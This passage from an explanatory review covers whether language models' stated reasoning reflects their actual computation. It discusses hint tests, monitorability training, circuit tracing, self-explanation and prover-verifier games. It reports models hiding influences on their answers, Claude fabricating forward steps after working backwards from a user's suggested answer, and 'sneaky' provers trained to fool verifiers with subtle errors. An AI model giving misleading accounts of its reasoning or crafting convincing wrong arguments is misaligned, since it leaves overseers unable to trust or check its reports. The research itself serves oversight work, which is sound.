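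This is a good argument about complex influences, but many of the influences that matter to experts are simple. For example, a model can adopt a diagnosis named in a letter without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can also reason far more without writing than earlier models could, so some hints that were complex enough to require written reasoning in 2025 probably no longer do.

### Which conclusions hold up

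Thought Injection shows that changing a model's chain of thought can change its answer, so the text is not merely decorative. Text that leaves out a hint can also still carry the hint's effect. The exact percentages are not general facts about models, since the result for DeepSeek-R1 alone ranges from 39 to 75 percent, depending on the hints and the judge.

When a model doesn't mention an influence, that is still poor evidence that the influence was absent. Even the best model in Young's study left out the hint in about one in ten changed answers by the stricter count, and Zaman and Srivastava's other measures do not add the missing information to the model's explanation.

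If a model volunteers that it is following the referral letter, the dermatologist has good reason to discount its agreement with the letter. The same statement is much weaker evidence if someone instructed the model to look for influences, because that instruction produced many false reports.

### Training on how well reasoning predicts the answer

Training a model to solve harder problems does not fix this. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also report more in it. Scores on the hint test rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

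*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. Its objective, conditional mutual information, measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the question.

To estimate it, they generate several chains of thought and outputs for the same question. They then compare how probable each output is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all the chains:

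reward = [log p(output after its own chain) − log(average p(output) over all chains)] / length of output

Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other chains. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the chains were so vague that the answer was equally probable after each, the reward would be zero.

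The training also concentrates on the less informative chains, so that a model can't raise its score just by improving the best ones. It penalizes the model when a given chain starts leading to different outputs, which discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings.

One experiment started from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that the researchers had trained to reason more briefly. A judge model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The training for brevity had lowered the score on advanced science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss in score.

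The training also slightly increased the share of chains with at least one step that clearly shifted the answer's probability, from 37.4 percent to at most 41.9 percent in the shortened model, though the margins of error overlap widely. The method had larger effects on models whose earlier training had made their reasoning misleading. In a coding task, for example, the model's description of its plan matched the program it wrote more often than before.

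Anwar and colleagues describe their evidence on faithfulness as tentative. They don't know whether the gains will last as models are trained further or get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The method also doesn't make the text easier to read or the reader more careful.

In hint tests, the formula also gives a model no incentive to mention a hint that it always follows. The formula rewards information that the question does not already provide, and a referral letter is part of the question. If a model always repeats the letter's diagnosis, that answer is almost certain after every chain, so the reward is close to zero whether or not the chain mentions the letter.

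*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a more direct reward. A judge model reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether a specified behavior will follow, while a separate check of the answer determines whether it did. The reward is 4 points for a correct detection, −2 for a miss or a false alarm, and 0 for correctly predicting that the behavior will not occur. The training does not reward accuracy separately or guarantee that the model stays as accurate on other tasks.

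### Training explanations to predict changed answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict the models' answers to altered versions of a question. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation for the Austrian phone customer, who could be told how much different data would have changed the result.

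The method takes a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it. The model being trained answers both. A second model, the simulator, sees the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and has to predict what the model answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

F = 1 if simulator(cued question, reasoning, answer, question without cue) = actual answer without cue, and otherwise F = 0

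If the model wrote that it chose C because of the professor, the simulator can infer that the model's answer may change without him. If the professor made no difference, the reasoning should not include him as a cause. When the reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state the influence accurately. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The model can still follow professors, as long as its reasoning shows when it does.

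Hase and Potts score the results with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a real influence, and how often it correctly reports no influence. If it detects 80 percent of influences and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases, the score is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85 percent. A model that reported the cue as an influence every time would score zero, so this method would not reward the false reports in Mehta's experiment.

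Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. Larger models started out no more faithful than smaller ones but gained more. Telling the models how the test worked or asking them to reason for longer helped less than training.

The gain was much smaller, only about 2 points in the simulator's accuracy, when the altered questions had nothing to do with cues. Another model wrote these questions by varying the originals, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The models therefore seem to have learned mostly to report cues, rather than to describe their reasoning in general. Zaman and Srivastava had warned against training models to mention artificial hints, and urged researchers to reward models for disclosing real influences instead.

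Even for cues, the improvement did not carry over from evidence for an answer to evidence against one. A model trained this way might report that it followed a letter saying "probably granuloma annulare", but fail to mention one that said "probably not ringworm".

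## How stated reasoning compares with the computation inside the model

Tests that delete a step or plant a hint examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the computation itself and compare it with what the model writes. In a detailed comparison published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model at the time, to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. The answer was right, but the explanation described a different method from the one the researchers found inside the network.

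### From neurons to features

Much of a layer's computation happens in neurons, simple units that each combine many numbers into one. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

Circuit tracing is a method for finding features and mapping how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in detail:

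1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using features. The training penalizes errors and also penalizes using many features at once. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
2. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly.
3. For a single prompt, they build a copy of the model with features in place of neurons. They keep the attention patterns recorded from the original and add error terms to make up for whatever the features miss. On that prompt, the copy's output matches the original's exactly.
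4. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows link the active features. An arrow's strength is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. If the activity is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the first feature contributes 1 to the second.
5. They remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
6. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing or swapping features and watching what changes.

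The last step is essential because the graph describes the copy, which may work differently from the original. For example, the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered Sacramento. *ADAG*, which automates the labelling and grouping, reports that other researchers have found a very similar two-step circuit in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B.

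### How Claude added 36 and 59

The addition example, 36 + 59, appears in both Anthropic papers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer, 95, back through parallel paths. One path estimated the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handled only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 worked like an entry in a memorized table, and led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

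Neither path could give the answer alone, because the estimate was too rough and a last digit of 5 fits 85 and 105 as well as 95. But only one number in any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the last digit together are enough to identify 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. In this method, which schools teach, the tens digit depends on the carry, so anything that disturbs the ones calculation should also disturb the tens.

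Ameisen and colleagues found no such dependence. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. With the 6 suppressed, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. That answer alone doesn't rule out the school method, which also gives 98 for 39 + 59.

Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 gave better evidence, because it spread Claude's answers over a range of only about five numbers. Someone using the school method who lost track of the ones would know only that the answer lay between 80 and 98, so Claude evidently had a separate, finer estimate of the size. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, though, because suppressing the 9 gave 91, while the same logic as before would predict 92.

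Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's training. The model learned to add as training adjusted its weights to predict the right numbers, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain how they add.

Llama-3.1-8B, like Claude, adds using several parallel computations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a single addition mechanism that the model reuses for plain sums, months, weekdays and times of day. Each computation in the mechanism is ambiguous by itself, but together they indicate one answer.

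Circuit tracing can also check the steps a model writes before its answer. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written "cosine" changed to fit them. Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer, although it presented its steps as a forward calculation. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude did calculate the root, whatever answer the user suggested.

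### What tracing leaves unexplained

These examples are successes from a method that often fails. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their best graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. This figure measures the numerical difference between the features' output and the neurons' output, so it does not mean that the features explain 78.3 percent of the model's reasoning. The missing part could be unimportant or decide the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer model with features in place of neurons and no error terms. On a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, its most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time.

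The method also takes attention patterns as given, which can contain the most interesting part of the computation. The researchers asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Claude answered B because that was the correct option's letter, but it didn't show how Claude had recognized 1945 as correct. A graph with the same gap would be little help to a dermatologist who wants to know why a model preferred one diagnosis to another.

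Even an attribution graph with no gaps would show only part of what researchers want to know. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such a graph records how strongly one part of the model influenced another, but not the function that connects them. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The paper breaks down the model's weights instead of its activity, but it still produces attribution graphs and describes its own explanations as incomplete.

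Another approach from 2026, the natural language autoencoder introduced by Anthropic researchers, describes a model's internal numbers in ordinary English. One copy of the model turns a list of these numbers into a short description, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate recovery. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the autoencoders for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. Each autoencoder covers a single layer.

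This method has produced useful leads. In one case, Claude ignored a tool's output and repeated an earlier answer. According to the description, Claude was using a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

However, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that recovering the numbers does not show that the description is true, because the description only has to contain enough information to identify the internal state. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a case file includes a referral letter. The words "there is a referral letter" might then be enough to recover the state, even if the state's role is to make the model agree with the family doctor.

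Tests that intervene on the model reduce this problem but don't remove it. In one experiment, researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and used the resulting difference in the model's internal state to steer it, which changed its choices. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs, since all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

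*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how easily an intervention can mislead. The study tests whether a model that explains an answer afterwards reuses the computation that produced it. A sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. In one model, an internal pattern encoded which answer the expert had named, and altering it affected the explanation more than altering a random pattern did. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

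A fourth model passed this control on one measure, although the edits compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that reuse is "not established", so it may still happen in some other way.

### Faithful at which level?

A written explanation can follow only some of a network's parallel paths, so even better tools would not make it match the computation completely. After pruning, the graph of the computation for a short prompt often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows between them, and a written explanation has to present whatever it keeps in sequence.

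The order in which a model writes its words can differ from the order of the computation behind them. In a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line, and the planned ending shaped the words leading up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested such planning by inserting a feature for a different word in 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70 percent of them.

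It therefore makes little sense to call an explanation faithful without naming a level of description. Claude's account of 36 + 59 gets a different verdict at each level:

| Level | What Claude's account implies | Does the trace support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 36 and 59 make 95 | Yes |
| Last digit | 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 | Yes |
| Order of steps | The tens wait for a carried 1 | No |
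| Individual features | Nothing | Not applicable |

Which level matters depends on the reader's purpose. A child learning to add can use Claude's account as it stands, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to predict the model's mistakes. The engineer would expect forgotten carries, which spoil only sums whose ones digits add up to ten or more, but a poor estimate of size could spoil any sum.

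For a doctor, a useful explanation usually refers to findings and diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

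The trace supported this. Features for preeclampsia were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely question changed to one about loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had also been active from the start.

Claude's explanation was faithful about the main diagnosis, but it left out the alternative diagnosis. It also omitted that the pregnancy had contributed most to the main diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure, and that the other findings had contributed much less. A doctor deciding which test to order might want to know the alternative and how much each finding contributed.

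In a harder case, a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Claude recommended asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain is more typical of a blocked heart artery than of heart failure. The graph included features for both conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared the likelihood of chest pain in each. The rationale for the rash did not show this weighing of evidence either.

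### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give wrong accounts of their own judgements. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

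Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such experiments explain their choices by applying everyday theories about what usually causes what, not by observing the actual causes. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and language models both justify an answer by talking about its subject, and that neither has transparent access to the mechanism that produced the answer. On this view, people who complain that models cannot explain themselves confuse giving reasons with tracing a mechanism.

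The parallel with people is fair as a warning against holding models to a standard that people don't meet. But people explain themselves with everyday theories about people, while a model learns those theories from human writing and applies them to a network that works differently. Someone who reports carrying the 1 when adding has usually done so, because a teacher taught her to add one step at a time. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that observers don't, such as what they were paying attention to.

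A model's explanations can also be tested in ways that a person's can't. A clinic can run the same case through a model a hundred times with one word changed, whereas nobody can send a passer-by back to the stockings with no memory of the first visit. The weakness of human self-reports is therefore a poor reason to accept a model's explanation without testing it. Researchers can also measure a model's internal workings and train it to describe them correctly, which is impossible with a person.

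### Training models to describe themselves

Privileged access is the idea that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than an outsider could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested it with three kinds of questions, and used measurements of the model to obtain the correct answers:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
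- If part of the computation for "Paris is the capital of" were replaced with the same part from "Rome is the capital of", would the output change, and to what?
- If a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question, would the answer change, and to what?

For the second and third kinds, they trained two models of similar size to answer questions about Qwen3-8B. One was Qwen3-8B itself and the other was Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each gave a fully correct answer:

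| Model answering questions about Qwen3-8B | Replaced computation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Models also needed less data to learn about themselves than about another model. Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features, and with 0.8 percent of the training examples it reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores. Qwen3-8B learned to describe Llama's features from the same examples and reached only 24 to 66 percent of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

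But some other models described Llama-3.1-8B just as well as it described itself. On a 100-point scale for the quality of feature descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when describing itself, and two closely related Llama models scored 77.0 and 77.1 when describing it. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a connection that matched its internal numbers to those of the smaller model. The advantage may therefore come from having a similar internal format rather than from being the same model. The table includes only one outside model, so a better-matched one might narrow those gaps too.

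Li and colleagues trained a copy to describe the original, but training can also change how the copy itself behaves, so its explanations could describe behavior it no longer has. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem by training Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed. They took the correct predictions from the model's answers with and without the cue before training, and used a penalty to discourage changes in its behavior.

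The behavior still drifted somewhat, and the explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior in 79 percent of cases with hints, 82 percent in a task about moral judgements and 63 percent in a task about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better. The effect persisted even when all the training explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent of examples, though overall accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.

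Guo and colleagues report ruling out that the new behavior was simply easier for any outside model to learn. In another experiment, they taught a model answers to nonsense questions without giving it explanations for them. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5 percent of these questions. A version that had never learned the answers did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that the explanations draw on something specific to the current model. However, the model could get the right answer by working out what it would say without the hint, even if it did not detect how the hint had affected its earlier answer. Internal changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its behavior, the correlation was still 0.53. Some of the overlap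 may therefore arise because both tasks involve processing the same question.

Models without such training show a weaker form of self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark of 796 items in four tasks, with each model's own output as the ground truth. Without writing out any reasoning, a model has to predict a particular word in its future reply, or the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. It also has to recognize which of several similar questions led to one of its replies, and guess a secret word from clues it wrote itself.

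On average, models predicted their own output better than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference). But the other models had no training on the output they had to predict. Another model trained on thousands of a model's replies might do as well. The benchmark also tests predictions of behavior, not descriptions of the computation behind it. Naphade and colleagues left such descriptions for future research and note that even large models have a very limited ability to produce them.

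Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders are a useful comparison for all three studies. A self-report may be correct even if an outsider could have given the same account, but then it isn't evidence that the speaker introspected. An accurate report from a second model would be just as useful to a clinic, and easier to treat as an independent check.

### Concepts that experts don't have

Researchers can label a feature "Texas" or "preeclampsia" because people already have those concepts. A model may also rely on patterns that experts have no word for, and then no explanation in familiar terms will be accurate at any level of description.

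Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues studied this possibility in chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its internal numbers that were stronger along the line of play it selected than along a worse alternative.

They then filtered the patterns in two ways. A pattern had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which suggested it was new to people. It also had to be teachable. To test this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the pattern, and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions with the same pattern.

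In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters solved chess puzzles based on the patterns, studied the moves and lines of play that AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The study had only four players and compared each with his or her own earlier score, so practice or luck could explain part of the improvement. Matching AlphaZero's moves also doesn't prove that a player grasped the pattern the researchers had extracted. A grandmaster might have learned something simpler, for example that AlphaZero often plays a quiet move instead of taking an immediate gain.

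The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without a written explanation. A dermatologist might learn an unnamed pattern similarly, from photographs that a model groups together. She would still need biopsies or follow-up visits to find out whether the pattern was medically significant. The grandmasters had less reason to doubt what they were learning, because AlphaZero had already beaten other strong programs with unusual moves.

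## Training models to give reasoning that a weaker checker can verify

Faithfulness matters little when a reader can check the whole argument, so developers can instead train a model to write correct solutions that a less capable reader can reliably distinguish from wrong ones. Most of the experiments use a small language model in place of that reader, because training requires far more judgements than people could supply.

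### Completeness and soundness

Researchers define checkability with two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, apply them to a model that writes solutions (the prover) and a model that scores them (the verifier):

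- **Completeness.** For every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover from the same family of models wrote it.

A verifier is complete if at least one prover can convince it of correct answers, and sound if no prover, even one trying to mislead it, can convince it of a wrong one. A verifier that correctly accepts 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, but only because 21 divides both, is not sound. A misleading prover could write 1071 = 7 × 153 and 462 = 7 × 66 and pass off 7 as the answer. A sound verifier also checks whether the two remaining factors share a divisor greater than 1, so it rejects 7 because 3 divides both 153 and 66.

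A model can become a misleading prover without anyone intending it. If its reward depends on a checker's approval, training reinforces whatever the checker approves, including convincing mistakes.

No person or neural network meets these definitions perfectly. In their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues settle for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

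### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a training game for two networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover earns a reward when the verifier says yes, whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore has a reason to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to mislead it when the correct answer is no.

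In one task, the verifier had to determine whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to check there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

Whether the game leads to honest checking depends on which player chooses its strategy first. Suppose the prover chooses first and the verifier then learns to interpret whatever the prover sends. Suppose also that half of the images contain a plus. The prover's loss on each image is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier answers yes. If the messages are informative enough for p to be 0.9 when there is a plus and 0.1 when there isn't, the average loss is about 1.20. If the messages contain no information, p is 0.5 for every image and the loss is about 0.69. The prover therefore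 minimizes its loss by sending uninformative messages.

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to say yes only when it finds a plus at the stated position. The prover then does best by sending the true position of a plus whenever there is one.

Anil and colleagues compared all the possible orders of play. They looked at the equilibria of each game, meaning the outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy:

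| Order of play | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the problem, then prover | Always complete and sound |
| Prover commits first, then verifier, then both see the problem | Useless messages |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Include good checking, but also a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Verifier sees the problem before it commits | Include a verifier that always gives the one answer that is right for that problem |

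A dermatologist can follow the same principle by deciding what evidence would convince her before she reads the model's rationale.

In experiments on two simple tasks, verifiers trained in this game remained reliable even when the researchers stopped training them and optimized the prover's messages directly to convince them. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

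### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, extended the game to language models that write out solutions to school mathematics problems. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. They divided the problems so that the two models never trained on the same ones, then repeated a three-step loop:

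1. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of both.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigned it one of two roles at random: "helpful", which called for a correct solution, or "sneaky", which called for an incorrect solution with a subtle flaw.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and started again from the original weights of both models.

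Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

- v, if v is positive and the solution suits the role
- −v, if v is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if v is zero or negative

A wrong solution that scores 0.6 above average therefore earns 0.6 in the sneaky role and −0.6 in the helpful role. The researchers also tried a reward that prioritized whether a solution suited its role over how convincing it was, but it worked less well. With this reward, helpful and sneaky solutions soon looked so different that a very small model could tell them apart, so the verifier could probably do well by recognizing their style instead of checking the mathematics.

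Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

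The training loop failed when the verifier was too weak or too strong. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers say poor tuning could explain some of this.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

A small verifier is useful to an expert only if solutions it can check are also easier for people to check. To test whether they are, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and were not told how well they were doing. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

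The team also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the original model. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

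This is good evidence that people could spot the mistakes of a model trained to give correct solutions. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed, but its result is a reason not to assume that a more robust verifier also makes people harder to mislead.

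Training a prover to be checkable also lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the prover trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. The checkable prover gave twice as many wrong answers, although errors do less harm when the reader catches them.

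### A solver and a translator

The tax arises at least partly because the model has to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only to be correct, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it.

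They also change the definition of completeness. The earlier definition required the helpful prover to solve every problem, but a model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable proofs for others. Their definition requires the verifier to accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct.

They prove that a game in which the verifier commits first is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions, and the verifier never accepts an incorrect solution of any kind. Like the earlier theorems, this one describes an ideal outcome and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

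In the experiment, the tax almost disappeared:

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. In the ordinary game, the prover had to write its proof without a separate chain of thought, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They used small models and did not test the translations on people, reporting only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not that a person can check its translations.

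Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, that an explanation reflects how the solver reached its answer. If a solver found 21 by repeated division, the translator could use factors instead, which is fine for a proof. But if a solver diagnosed granuloma annulare because of a referral letter, the translator could attribute the diagnosis to the rash's smooth surface and still count as faithful.

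A translator also has to keep the solver's answer when that answer is wrong. In the game that the theorem describes, the translator then gets a higher reward for a more convincing argument, and the verifier is the reader's only protection. The actual training penalizes convincing arguments for wrong answers, which is possible only because the researchers know the correct answers.

### Reasoning that other models can continue

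Another way to train for clarity is to test whether other models can continue the reasoning from partway through. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, REMUL. A "speaker" model answers a question, and software cuts off its chain of thought after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the lines. Three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

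With this reward alone, the speaker models acknowledged hints about 4 percentage points more often, but their accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. When the researchers added a reward for correct answers, the two goals interfered with each other and accuracy stopped improving during training. They therefore trained accuracy in a separate step that adjusted only the final answer. The complete method raised acknowledgement of hints by an average of 2.5 points, and it raised accuracy by 1.8 points for one model and 1.5 for the other.

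The reasoning's average legibility score also rose slightly, from about 93 to 94 out of 100, but another language model assigned the scores. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not ask people to read the reasoning.

Unlike a prover-verifier game, REMUL has no opponent looking for errors. If a false step is easy to follow, all the listeners may follow it to the same wrong answer, and the speaker then receives the full reward. The speaker could also earn the full reward by stating its answer in the first few lines. This does not seem to have happened much, because on most of the tests the trained model needed more of its reasoning than before to reach the correct answer.

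The listeners also see the original question. If it included a referral letter, they might follow the letter without saying so, as the speaker did, and their agreement would not be evidence of whether the letter had influenced the answer.

### Arguments too long for one reader

A dermatologist can check three sentences about a rash, but not a thousand-step analysis of a patient's records. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge arguments too long for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each system can challenge part of the other's argument, then part of the reply, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

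Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate debate between two models with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that uses a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

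Debate could greatly reduce the number of claims a judge has to check. If every claim depends on two smaller ones, an argument with twenty levels ends in about a million elementary claims. The debate follows a single path through them, so the judge has to decide only the claim at the end of that path. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle very large problems this way. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so that the honest one would always know which claim to challenge.

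Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption failed in practice. In their tests, people played all the roles and debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. He would choose a subclaim that was probably true if his answer was right, but had only about an even chance of being true if his answer was wrong. He then argued that the subclaim supported his answer, and repeated the process many times. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

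Random checks do not help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20 of them:

| False steps among the 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 88% |

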